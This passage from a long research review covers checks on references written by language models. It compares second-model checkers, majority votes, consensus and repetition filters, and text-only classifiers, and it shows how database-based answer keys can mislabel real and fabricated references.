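However, much of the pattern comes from how readily each model flags references in general. Kim and colleagues divided the models into those that wrongly flag more than 30% of real works and those that flag fewer. Pairs within a group had an average kappa of 0.54, compared with 0.34 for pairs across the groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which flags few references, agreed more with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (0.72) than with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.62). Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a kappa of 0.75, but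 they were also the two most accurate models, so much of their agreement comes from both being right.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B are the only pair with a full count of shared mistakes. They gave the same verdict on 894 entries, with a kappa of 0.45. Nearly a third of those shared verdicts (274) were wrong, so agreement between the two models did not reliably confirm a verdict. Most of the shared errors were real works that both models flagged.

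DeepSeek and Qwen also both missed 30 of the same bad entries. Given their separate detection rates, they would have shared about 8 misses if their misses were unrelated. Qwen missed more than half of the roughly 54 bad entries that DeepSeek missed, so the second opinion helped much less than the two detection rates suggest.

These shared misses need not come from similar training, because some entries are hard for nearly every model. The hardest fabrications in the benchmark were real titles with another paper's authors and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". The median model caught 52% of the first kind and 67% of the second. Catching either kind requires exact recall of a particular record, and a second model is likely to have trouble recalling the same records as the first. A second model working from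 memory is probably more useful for catching wholly invented works than for catching these two kinds.

Rewording the question can change a single model's verdicts. Kim and colleagues tried four versions of their instructions on 150 entries. Switching from the standard version to one of the others changed GPT-5.1's verdict on about 26% of the entries, on average. The model wrongly flagged 58% of the real works in this sample with the standard wording and 21% with a terse one. A fair comparison between a self-check and a second model must therefore use the same wording for both.

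It's also hard to tell in advance which of two models will be stricter. In the benchmark, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged far more real works than Claude Sonnet 4.6. *CiteAudit* (2026) tested neighbouring versions on a different set of generated references and found the reverse. GPT-5.2 flagged no real references but missed more of the fabrications, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the most fabrications but wrongly flagged many real works. A rule based on the benchmark, such as "trust Claude when it flags and GPT when it passes", would have failed on the references in *CiteAudit*.

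### Adding more votes

The "either" and "both" rules extend naturally to larger panels. Kim and colleagues treated the twelve models' stored verdicts as votes.

| Rule for flagging | Bad entries caught | Real works flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 12 flags | 99.5% | 88.1% |
| At least 7 of 12 flag | 77.9% | 19.1% |
| At least 11 of 12 flag | 49.5% | 4.7% |

The majority vote caught fewer fabricated references and wrongly flagged more real ones than Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, which caught 91.6% and wrongly flagged 16.1%. Weaker models that made similar mistakes outvoted the better ones. A carefully chosen panel can still help, but choosing one requires test material with known answers, and anyone who has that could simply pick the best single model.

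In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues gave three models 132 entries without their labels. Eighty were bad references from documented incidents, mostly in published papers, and 52 were real papers that the researchers had at first mislabelled as fabricated. The majority vote was correct for 78 of the 80 bad references but only 17 of the 52 real papers. Using that vote to check the original labels would therefore have confirmed most of the researchers' mistakes.

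The three models agreed little with one another. Kappa was 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.27 for Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.03 for DeepSeek and Gemini. DeepSeek was right 87% of the time and the majority vote 72%, although in the main test DeepSeek had wrongly flagged more real works than any of the other eleven models. These figures probably exaggerate how badly such a panel would do on ordinary references, because the 52 papers were unusually hard cases that had already been mislabelled once, and "uncertain" counted as a flag.

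Agreement between models is also no reason to trust their verdict unless the models are more accurate than chance. Xu and colleagues asked their 13 models to judge 100 references from published papers, half of them valid, with search switched on. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate model, ERNIE, reached 56%, flagging all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

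### Judges without access to the evidence

Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* that one model can't verify another's citations without outside data. They asked models about rare neuromuscular diseases and checked the PubMed identifiers in the answers, which are the numbers that the PubMed database assigns to papers. When told to give one for every claim, Claude Opus 4.6 supplied 577, of which 15% led to a relevant paper, 79% to a real paper on an unrelated subject and 6% to nothing. The researchers report that other models, acting as judges, rated fabricated citations as valid.

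They also compared ordinary answers with answers from a system that attaches verified identifiers to its claims. Three neurologists rated the answers with identifiers between 0.67 and 1.65 points higher for verifiability. The model judges' scores showed no such difference. Scores from such judges could agree perfectly with one another and still not reflect the feature that mattered to the specialists.

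Checking a bare identifier from memory is close to a worst case, because a model is far less likely to recognise a string of digits than a title with authors and a journal. In the benchmark, some models caught most invented works when given the full entry. Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion is probably right for identifiers but too sweeping for complete references.

In their own study, giving the judge the relevant text seems to have mattered more than using a different model as the judge. GPT-4.1 checked a sample of 200 claims from answers it had written itself, using the abstracts of the cited papers. It marked two claims as contradicted by the abstract, and both were errors. A clinician had separately judged two of the cited papers off-topic. These papers appeared seven times in the sample, and GPT-4.1 did not count them as support any of those times. Two contradictions are too few to estimate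 what it missed.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Research on other tasks helps explain the shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on test questions and on screening job applications. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

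The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to verdicts on references. A verdict has only two possible values, so two checkers that are both wrong about a reference always give the same verdict, and it is more useful to measure how often that happens. The figure is more relevant when two models are asked who wrote a work, because their wrong answers can differ. If both attribute an invented title to the same famous author, their answers will seem to confirm each other.

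*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity between models after removing the agreement expected from accuracy alone. This addresses the weakness of kappa in the worked example, where two checks with unrelated mistakes still scored 0.29. Goel, Struber and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

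Together, the two studies weaken the case for simply choosing the strongest available checker. A stronger model will usually make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes the generator also makes. Nobody seems to have measured how far this applies to references. The 30 misses that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B shared are consistent with it, although neither model was a particularly accurate checker.

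Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text, is a separate worry. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare news summaries written by models and people. The models recognised their own summaries more often than they would by chance, and tended to rate them higher. Training models to recognise their own text better also increased the preference, which suggests that recognition contributes to it.

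A model has much less to recognise in a bibliographic entry than in a summary, because the entry has a fixed format and little room for style. Judging whether a work exists is also different from judging whether a text is good. GPT-5.1 passed slightly more of its own fabrications than the other two models did, but the gap could be chance, and it passed more of the real works too. One experiment with requested fabrications can't rule out that models favour their own references, and using a different model as the checker is easy. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), for example, describes a procedure that sends doubtful references to GPT-5.4-mini, a model outside the group that wrote them, to be checked again with web search.

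### Cross-examination

Besides giving its own verdict, a second model can question the model that made a claim. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LM vs LM*. The second model generates questions about things that should follow from the claim, adds follow-up questions if necessary, and then decides whether the answers contradict the claim or each other. The method detected false answers to general-knowledge questions better than the alternatives they tried.

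An examiner could ask what the cited paper found, what data it used and which other papers its authors wrote together. These questions extend the indirect check, which is limited to asking for the authors. The generator has to answer from memory, so the questions could expose a fabrication even if the examiner was never trained on the subject.

The method has a weakness that matters for references. If the generator invents three authors, their names remain in the conversation, and it can easily build on them when answering the next question. An examiner should therefore ask at least some of its questions in fresh sessions, as Agrawal and colleagues did with their author question, and compare the answers.

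SAC3, which compares answers to reworded questions across several models, avoids that problem by using models that have not seen the earlier answers. Suppose we ask GPT-4 and a second model who wrote "Quantum Computing: A Primer for Understanding and Implementation", a book GPT-4 invented. They will probably name different people, because there is no real book to recall, and the mismatch exposes the fabrication. But for the invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", the second model may well answer Hillier and Lieberman, as GPT-4 did three times, because those names go with the real textbook in both models' training data.

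Obscure real papers cause the opposite error, as they do in a self-check, because two models that both have to guess the authors will usually guess differently. Comparing two models' answers therefore works best when at least one of them knows the literature. Conflicting answers don't show which model is right, if either is, so somebody still has to look the paper up.

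## When several models produce the same reference

A consensus filter sends the original request to several models and keeps the references that more than one of them gives, without asking any model to judge them. Naser tested this with the ten models in the audit, counting each distinct title once and treating a reference as matched if its title, authors and year together were close enough to a database record.

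| Number of models giving the title | Titles matched |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 91.8% |
| 4 | 92.1% |
| 5 or more | 97% |

For all titles given by three or more models, the match rate was 95.6%.

A repetition filter works the same way with a single model. Naser sent each request to each model three times. References that appeared in only one of the three answers matched 28.6% of the time, and those that appeared in two or more matched 88.9% of the time.

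Naser overstates the benefit of consensus by describing it as a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting one model. The 16.5% applies only to titles that no other model gave, while a single model's full list also includes well-known papers that other models give. Across the whole audit, 58% of references matched, and nearly 89% of GPT-5-mini's matched without any filter.

The 95.6% may also be too high for ordinary requests, because some of Naser's prompts included a list of real papers to choose from. Models given a list will often have agreed on real papers without recalling anything, and Naser doesn't report the filters' results separately for prompts without a list.

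### Why real works recur

A well-known paper appears many times in most models' training text under the same title, so models that have retained the title will write it the same way. A fabricated title has no common source, and if two models produce a different word at any point, their titles will differ.

Suppose two models, asked for the same reference, choose the same next word 80% of the time. They would invent the same ten-word title about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and the same four-word title about 41% of the time. If they chose the same word only half the time, the ten-word figure would fall to 0.1%. These rates are hypothetical, but the filter should probably work worst on short, generic titles such as "A survey on X".

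Naser's table allows a rough test of whether models invent titles independently. When two models give the same title instead of just one, the odds that it matches rise from about 0.2 to about 7, a factor of 35. If the models chose independently, with one fixed chance of giving any real title and a smaller one of giving any invented title, a third model would multiply the odds by 35 again. The match rate would then be 99.6%, but it was 91.8%, so the odds rose by a factor of only 1.6.

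This is probably partly because the first jump is inflated. Every garbled version of a real title counts as a separate title, usually from one model. Some of the unmatched titles on which three models agree may also be real works that the databases missed. When Naser had a model with web search check 75 references that were well short of a match, 8 turned out to be real. The remaining possibility is that models sometimes invent the same title.

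Xu and colleagues repeated their requests and scored how consistently each reference recurred. Valid references scored as high as 0.58 on average for DeepSeek and 0.57 for Qwen-3, while bad ones averaged at most 0.23 for any model. The papers that recurred most were famous, such as "U-Net" in computer vision. Bad references still recur sometimes, so a filter that keeps repeated references will pass some fabricated ones. The filter also needs some randomness in the model's choice of words. A model set to pick the most likely word every time would give nearly the same list in each run, and almost everything would pass.

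In the biomedical study by Topaz and colleagues, fifty of the passages had carried a fabricated reference in print, so the researchers could test whether a model given the same context would invent the same reference. The models almost never did, as their titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fabrications, where 1 means identical, and only 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped. This compares the models with whoever or whatever wrote the published references, not with one another.

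Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, found that models' inventions have more in common than this suggests. They asked one model to write a multiple-choice question about a made-up concept, in physics for example, and to mark one of four answers as correct. A second model then answered the question without seeing the key. The concept didn't exist, so no answer was really right, and random guessing would have scored 25%. The thirteen models averaged 54%, and did better on questions written by models from their own family. The average rose to 86% when the first model wrote a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, even though the second model never saw the paragraph.

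Simple clues, such as the correct answer often being the longest, didn't fully explain these scores. The models seem to invent things in similar ways, which would make two of them more likely to fabricate the same reference. But choosing among four finished answers is much easier than composing an identical title, and the models in this experiment are now old.

### Overlap between related models

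Naser measured how far two models' lists overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of titles on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Most pairs of models scored between 0.15 and 0.25. If two models each list 100 titles, an index of 0.2 means that they share about 33. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano scored 0.540, equivalent to about 70 shared titles, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.312. Models from the same family probably learned from much the same data, so their agreement on a reference is weaker evidence that it is real.

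Some of the overlap arises because any two models that mostly list famous papers will share references, whether or not the models are related. The two GPT-5 models had the lowest unmatched rates in the audit and favoured famous papers, with a median of more than 1,000 citations among their matched references. Naser doesn't report how often related models share unmatched titles, which would be more useful to know.

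A common developer doesn't guarantee overlap. Claude Haiku 4.5 had overlap scores between 0.092 and 0.132 with every other model, including its predecessor, Claude Haiku 3.5. Even models from different developers are not fully independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that verdicts from ten model judges provided about as much information as verdicts from 3.5 independent ones.

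### Real works that the filter discards

Naser reports how many of the retained titles matched, but not how many real works the filter removed. Judging by the overlap figures, it probably removed many. If two models each list 100 titles and share 33, a filter that keeps only shared titles discards 67 from each list. Suppose that 89 of one model's titles are real, roughly GPT-5-mini's match rate. Even if the 67 discarded titles include all 11 that aren't real, the filter still removes 56 real ones. It therefore removes the most real works when the generator is accurate.

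Asking more models recovers some of these works, since a title then has more chances to recur. Naser's rule required three out of ten models to produce the same reference. Naser puts the minimum cost at three times that of a single query, but if a user asks only three models, the same rule requires all three to agree, which would discard far more references.

The works that remain are likely to be well known. The median citation count of matched references in the audit ranged from 359 to 1,133, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the four fields. A consensus filter favours famous papers even more, because they are the ones several models can reproduce. It could be useful for a list of classic papers, but it is a poor way to check a literature review in a narrow specialty.

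The filter is even harder to use on a finished manuscript, because the checker doesn't have the request that produced the reference and must guess a suitable one. If other models then suggest different papers, that is weak evidence of fabrication, because most topics have many papers worth citing. Agreement on a title also doesn't verify the rest of the entry, since several models may attach different invented co-authors to the same real paper.

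### False references that models could share

There seems to be no documented case of several models independently writing the same fabricated reference from memory. The closest examples come from published papers, where people have copied false references from one another.

Xu and colleagues found the title "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift" in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations to it. The real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". The error may have come from OpenReview, a peer-review website whose citation button returned the wrong title. Because the paper exists, the reference is corrupted rather than fabricated. Niimi estimated that GPT-4.1 begins to recall bibliographic entries at about 90 citations, so several models could plausibly have learned the wrong title,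 although the correct one is presumably more common in their training text.

In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes a nonexistent paper, attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva, that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. The two did publish together on related subjects. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, although Tay warns that the sources are poor and the dates may be wrong. He doubts that such errors are common enough in training data to affect what models write, and he knows of no study that has tested it. He suggests checking whether known false references turn up unusually often in models' output.

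The supply of false references is growing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in four large collections of papers and estimated that those collections would gain 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Developers often train models on these papers. A fabrication that appears once is unlikely to affect a model much, but several models could learn one that people copy many times. A consensus filter would then pass the fabrication for the same reason it passes real works.

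### Judging a reference by its text alone

Naser also trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to separate matched from unmatched references without consulting a database or another model. It uses 27 features of the text, including the length of the title, whether the title contains a colon, the number of authors, the year, the length of the journal's name, and whether the entry has a DOI (a digital identifier for a publication).

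No single feature was very informative. The best was the year, with an AUC of 0.619, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Matched references were 11.7 years old on average and unmatched ones 10.5. The next four best features all described the author list, which tended to be shorter in unmatched references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also found that hallucinated references in real papers list fewer authors, so this pattern isn't limited to Naser's prompts.

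Combining the features works much better. Naser's best classifier used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Naser trained it on four-fifths of the references and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating the process so that each fifth was the test set once. The average AUC was 0.876, and the classifier sorted 79.1% of references correctly, compared with 58.3% for calling every reference real.

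The classifier may partly have learned to predict the behaviour of Naser's matching program. Many of its "hallucinated" examples were real papers that had narrowly missed the cut-off. Authors' names also counted towards the match score, so an incomplete author list could both lead the classifier to flag a reference and stop that reference from matching.

It may also have learned to recognise particular papers. A famous paper appears many times in the data, and a random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set. The exact lengths of its title and author list, together with its year, are almost enough to identify it. A fairer test would keep all copies of a title in the same set.

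To see whether the classifier works on references from a model it wasn't trained on, Naser trained it on nine models' references and tested it on the tenth's, repeating this for each model. The average AUC fell to 0.834. For seven models, the AUC was between 0.836 and 0.916, with GPT-4o-mini the highest. It was 0.761 for GPT-5-nano, 0.739 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. At 0.672, the classifier would rank a random unmatched reference as more credible than a random matched one about a third of the time. This test doesn't rule out the fingerprint problem, because the other nine models cite many of the same papers as the tenth.

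The classifier can fail on a new generator that writes references differently. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified real papers about equally often, but Sonnet named the authors correctly in 28.7% of those references and Opus in 78.7%. Models from the same developer can therefore differ greatly in how they list authors. If a newer model also gives its fabrications long, varied author lists, the classifier loses some of its most useful clues. Reformatting references can also affect the classifier, since some citation styles use "et al." and others list every author.

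Naser suggests running the classifier first and flagging the most suspicious references without looking them up, which might avoid 40% to 60% of database queries. That would be risky in fields where people often publish alone, because a short author list in those fields is not a sign of fabrication.

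## Testing the verdicts against bibliographic databases

To grade a checker, researchers need a list that labels each reference as real or bad. Making one by hand is slow. Xu and colleagues needed sixteen research assistants and about a month to review 2,530 doubtful references. For larger collections, researchers use a program that looks up each reference in bibliographic databases and labels it by how closely it matches a record.

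### From a reference to a label

Suppose a model writes this reference:

Vaswani, A., Shazeer, N., Parmar, N., et al. (2017). Attention Is All You Want. *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems*.

The program first has to parse the reference, splitting it into authors, title, venue, year and any identifier. Naser did this with regular expressions, which are patterns that match pieces of text such as a year in brackets. In their test of 13 models, Xu and colleagues avoided much of this work by asking for references in a format that names each field. For references in published papers, they used a parsing program called GROBID and had a language model try again when a reference could not be found.

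The program then searches bibliographic databases for the title. Most studies use several because no database covers everything. Crossref holds the details that publishers supply when they register a DOI. OpenAlex is a broader index with many preprints and open-access works, and Semantic Scholar is strong in computer science and biomedicine. DBLP covers only computer science, and PubMed covers mainly biomedicine. "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al.) should be in DBLP but not in PubMed. It may also be missing from Crossref, because papers from its conference often have no DOI.

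The search returns the closest records, and a matching rule decides whether any of them is close enough. Naser gives each record a score out of 100:

score = 60·*J* + 20·*a* + 20·*y*

Here *J* is the Jaccard index of the words in the two titles, *a* is the overlap between the authors' surnames, and *y* is the agreement between the years. A reference that scores at least 80 in any of the three databases is "confirmed", one that scores from 65 to 79 is "probable", and the rest are "hallucinated".

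Xu and colleagues compare only the titles. They count the edits needed to turn one title into the other, where an edit adds, removes or replaces a single character. In its usual form, the similarity is:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer title

They accept a reference as valid if its similarity to some record is above 0.9.

"Attention Is All You Want" and the real title share four of their six distinct words, so *J* is 0.67 and contributes 40 points. If the authors and the year get full marks, the total is exactly 80 and the reference is confirmed. If the program deducts even one point for the five authors omitted by "et al.", the reference becomes probable. Changing "need" to "want" takes four edits in a title of 25 characters, so the similarity is 0.84 and the reference is invalid under the title rule.

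The table gives the results for this and some other references, scored so that a wrong year or an entirely different author list earns no points.

| Reference | Weighted score | Label by score | Title similarity | Label by title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Attention Is All You Want", right authors and year | 80 | Confirmed | 0.84 | Invalid |
| "Attention Is All You Want", right authors, wrong year | 60 | Hallucinated | 0.84 | Invalid |
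| "Attention Is All You Need", wrong authors, right year | 80 | Confirmed | 1.00 | Valid |
| "Attention Is All You Need", wrong authors and year | 60 | Hallucinated | 1.00 | Valid |
| The AugMix paper under its wrong title, right authors and year | 86 | Confirmed | Well below 0.9 | Invalid |

A reference with a wrong title can still pass under the weighted score if its other details are right. The title rule checks only the title, and it is stricter with short titles. One changed word is enough to reject the five-word Vaswani title, but a title of ten or twelve words would usually still pass with one word changed.

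Zhao and colleagues also use a weighted score, but their measure of title similarity is more generous. It gives full marks when one title contains every word of the other. A made-up sequel that adds a subtitle to a famous title would therefore get full marks for its title, and it would pass if it also listed the original's authors and year. Their rule would also accept "Attention Is All You Want", which would score about 0.93 against a cut-off of 0.85.

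These rules must explain some of the difference between the audits' fabrication rates, because each rule would label the same list of references differently. How much of the difference they explain is unknown, since nobody seems to have applied all the rules to one list.

### Real works that the key calls fabricated

Missing records are the most obvious cause of wrong labels. Zhao and colleagues warn that preprints, workshop papers and articles in regional journals may be absent from both databases they used, Crossref and Semantic Scholar. Missing records also skew comparisons between fields, because a field with poor database coverage will appear to have more fabrications.

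Even a record that exists can be hard to find. Xu and colleagues searched Google Scholar and DBLP for "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", a reference attributed to Kenny and Keane, and got no results. After a long manual search, they found the paper under a title that spells out both abbreviations and adds a subtitle of more than ten words. Naser's rule would give this reference only about 50 points, so either rule would reject a real paper cited with the correct authors and venue.

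A search that finds nothing is not enough to show that a work doesn't exist. One reference was to a paper called "Heimdallr", supposedly from a 2021 conference on operating systems. The team checked the complete proceedings and confirmed that the paper wasn't there. This kind of check is conclusive, but it only works when the reference names a venue with a full contents list.

Databases also sometimes fail to answer a search. Kim and colleagues found that in one run of a lookup program, 53.7% of entries had at least one search that never finished. After they added access keys and slowed the program to 20 requests a minute, the share fell to 10.0%. The time per entry also fell, from 5.7 seconds to 2.4, because the program no longer wasted time on repeated attempts. A program that treats an unanswered search as a missing record will label real works as fabricated, and it may label them differently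 the next day. Kim and colleagues did not control for this problem in their own results, and they note that other benchmarks don't report it.

Parsing faults have a similar effect. If a parser loses the authors and the year, a reference with a perfect title scores 60 under Naser's rule and counts as hallucinated. Many of Naser's prompts asked for the names of all authors, yet the parsed references had only about two on average, even though papers in artificial intelligence and biomedicine usually have more. The parser may have missed some names, or the models may have left them out.

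Other parsing failures remove references from the count. Xu and colleagues extracted 88% of the references they had requested and excluded unreadable output from their rates. Fewer than half of the answers from one ByteDance model were in a readable format, so its published rate covers only the references it formatted correctly.

### Bad references that the key calls real

An identifier that works is weak evidence that a reference is real. A model can attach a real paper's DOI to an invented title, just as Claude Opus 4.6 gave PubMed numbers that mostly led to papers on unrelated subjects. Kim and colleagues tested a program that only checks whether each DOI leads somewhere. It caught 21.8% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the real ones. The program can't test entries without a DOI, which make up 53% of the real entries in the main public set.

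A better program, like the one Zhao and colleagues built, compares the record behind the DOI with the rest of the reference. But references without a DOI are harder to confirm. When the researchers told models not to claim access to their training documents, the models gave fewer DOIs. For Llama 3.1, the share of references with a DOI fell by 11.4 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues think this moved some references from "existing" to "unresolved", so part of the apparent drop in quality may reflect missing DOIs rather than worse recall.

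Some databases also contain records of works that don't exist. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Xu and colleagues found such an entry for a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips with thermal maps. Several papers cited it, but the volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal, and the article was not in its archive. Google Scholar also lists citations to the wrong AugMix title, so a program that accepted such entries would find an exact match for that title.

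Exact-title web searches may be becoming less reliable for checking whether a reference is real. In a 2023 experiment, Agrawal and colleagues counted a title as real if a Bing search for its exact wording returned any result. That was reasonable when few invented titles had reached the web. Published papers now contain many fabricated references, so an exact search may find the fabrication in one of their bibliographies.

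### People check the labels

Several teams have had people check a sample of their labels. Four computer scientists labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles for Agrawal and colleagues. They agreed with the Bing labels on 99% to 100% of the titles, and almost perfectly with one another. This suggests that people who can search can usually tell whether a computer-science title exists. The result is less informative about references with authors, venues and years, because those can be partly right.

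Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the model-written references that their program had rejected and found that eight had been wrongly rejected: four sources that weren't papers, three poorly indexed works and one work from outside the field. They also checked 400 that the program had accepted, and all were valid.

The same title rule did much worse on references in published papers. The program flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million, and the manual review found that 1,301 of these were real works and another 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. Only 739, or 29%, were bad. Real references so outnumber bad ones in published papers that wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them produces more false flags than correct ones. The rule can therefore be accurate enough to test verdicts on a model's references but not on a journal's.

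The team also checked 400 references from published papers that the program had accepted, and again found no bad ones. But a sample of 400 with no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean around 16,000 bad references in 2.2 million, far more than the 739 the team found. The check shows that nearly all the accepted references are good, but not that the program found most of the bad ones.

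Zhao and colleagues report a less comfortable result. They checked 100 of their program's labels by hand, using Google Scholar and DBLP.

| Program's label | People said existing | People said unresolved | People said fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Unresolved | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 2 | 29 |

The program and the people agreed on 75 references, with a kappa of 0.63. When the program labeled a reference as existing, it was almost always right, and 29 of its 33 "fabricated" labels were correct. However, it left unresolved more than a third of the references that people judged fabricated. If the whole collection followed the same pattern, between 33% and 75% of references would be fabricated, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 16% to 55% according to the program's labels.

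The researchers also left 18 of the 100 references unresolved. Any study that labels such references "real" or "fabricated" anyway adds errors to its answer key, and a checker that returns "uncertain" may be giving the best available answer. The researchers assigned all 100 labels themselves, and the paper reports no kappa for agreement between separate human raters, so it's unclear how often another person would have made the same decisions.

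The benchmark by Kim and colleagues has no such human figure either, and they list agreement between human raters as future work.

### Checking Naser's labels with a model

GPT-4.1-mini checked Naser's borderline references, judging 75 from each of the three score groups. It had to search the web for each reference's exact title and authors and label the reference "real", "plausible but unverifiable" or "fabricated".

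The groups differ greatly in size, so the three results need weighting before they can describe the whole audit. The last column below multiplies each group's size by the share of its sample that the model did not label as real.

| Score | References in the audit | Judged real | Estimated number not real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 40,529 | 75 of 75 | 0 |
| 65 to 79 | 16,939 | 71 of 75 | 903 |
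| Below 65 | 12,089 | 8 of 75 | 10,800 |
| Total | 69,557 | | 11,703 |

Naser's main analysis counts everything below 80 as hallucinated. That gives 29,028 of 69,557 references, or 41.7%. If GPT-4.1-mini is right, the true figure is:

11,703 / 69,557 ≈ 17%

Most of the difference comes from the middle group, which contains more than half of the references that Naser counts as hallucinated but hardly any of the estimated fabrications. Because the samples are small, the 17% could be off by about two percentage points in either direction. It could be too low by slightly more than that, because finding no errors in a sample of 75 confirmed references doesn't prove that there are none among all 40,529.

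If the same shares held for every model in the audit, the range of rates would shrink from 11–57% to roughly 8–22%. The order also changed when Naser repeated the ranking with 65 as the cut-off. Kimi K2.5 fell from sixth place to last, and Llama 4 Scout rose from ninth to sixth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.76. Naser calls the published rates upper bounds, which is fair, but the abstract gives them without that warning.

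A perfect checker would flag exactly the 11,703 works that don't exist and pass everything else. With a cut-off of 80, however, the answer key would also count more than 17,000 real works as fabricated, so the checker's detection rate would appear to be only 40%. With a cut-off of 65, it would appear to detect 89% of fabricated works and wrongly flag 1.6% of real ones.

There are good reasons to doubt the 17%, however. The models that Xu and colleagues tested as judges did worse than guessing on average, even with search switched on, although the search tools may not have worked properly. A model that searches for a title may also wrongly accept a similar paper as a match.

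The human judges in the study by Zhao and colleagues were much harsher on references in the middle group, judging only 4 of 35 to be real and 16 to be fabricated. If 16 in 35 of Naser's middle group were also fabricated, the overall rate would be about 27%. That estimate is probably too high, because Zhao's middle group covers a wider range of scores and uses a more lenient title measure, so it can include weaker matches. The older models in that study also fabricated more. Human verdicts on a few hundred references from Naser's middle group would resolve much of the uncertainty.

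Under Naser's rule, a correct title and a correct year already add up to 80 points, so every reference in the middle group must differ from its closest record in the title, the year or both. Some of these differences will be harmless, such as a preprint's year instead of the published version's, and others may come from the parser. But many of the 71 "real" references are probably corrupted references to real works. If so, the drop from 41.7% to 17% comes largely from no longer counting them.

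Naser draws a stronger conclusion from the scores, that models go wrong mainly by distorting real references rather than inventing new ones. Naser classes 31% of the references scoring below 80 as "near misses", meaning corrupted versions of real titles with scores from 50 to 64, and only 6% as outright fabrications, with scores below 30. These names are stronger than the scores justify. A reference whose authors and year match some record gets 40 points before the program compares the titles, so it needs a Jaccard index of only 0.17 to reach 50. Two six-word titles that share two words would be enough. A wholly invented paper attributed to researchers who published on the subject that year would therefore often count as a near miss. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts are consistent with this, since it judged only 8 of the 75 references scoring below 65 to be real.

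### When the checker and the key make the same mistakes

If researchers use verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini with search to correct the database labels, and then grade a similar model with search against the corrected labels, the test is circular. Mistakes that both models make will count as correct answers.

This circularity can also arise when no language model was used to make the answer key. If a real conference paper has few citations and no database lists it, the database program labels it fabricated. A checker working from memory has probably never encountered the paper and flags it too. The study then records a correct detection, although the checker and the key are both wrong.

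This happened in the benchmark by Kim and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 19 flags on mislabelled papers would have counted as correct detections under the old labels, but they are false alarms under the new ones. The number is small in a set of 1,119 entries, but such errors always favour a checker that flags unfamiliar works.

The way the team screened GPT-5.1's invented references may explain some of the mislabelling. They discarded an entry as a copy of a real paper only if its title was at least 85% similar to the real one and its author list overlapped by at least half. This removed about 12% of the entries. But models often reproduce a real title and invent most of the co-authors. Such an entry would fail the author condition and stay in the set, labelled as a fabrication.

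Kim and colleagues included a paper as a real entry only if they found its title in at least two databases, its authors and venue were consistent, and any DOI worked. This makes the "real" labels reliable, but it also excludes papers that databases miss, so a checker that relies on databases will raise fewer false alarms in the benchmark than on ordinary reference lists. The researchers acknowledge this advantage but point out that it doesn't decide the results by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from memory, wrongly flagged 5.0% of real works and their own database program wrongly flagged 5.1%.

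The screening probably also helps checkers that work from memory. The real entries came mainly from DBLP, whose records may well be in the models' training data, and papers at major machine-learning conferences are widely discussed online. When a model accepts such an entry as real, the test can't show whether it judged well or had already seen the record.

Xu and colleagues chose their cut-off of 0.9 using the same collections they later measured. Only 0.4% of the references in published papers had a title similarity of 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those written by models. This gap suggests that the cut-off is sensible, but it doesn't independently prove that the rejected model-written references are fabricated. Their hand check of 400 rejected references is much better evidence, because people searched for those works again without relying on the similarity score.

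More checks of that kind are the obvious remedy. The people doing them should sample every group of labels, including the accepted ones, and use publishers' own contents lists where they can. They should judge the references without seeing the checker's verdict or the program's label, so that neither influences them.

### Whether corrupted references count

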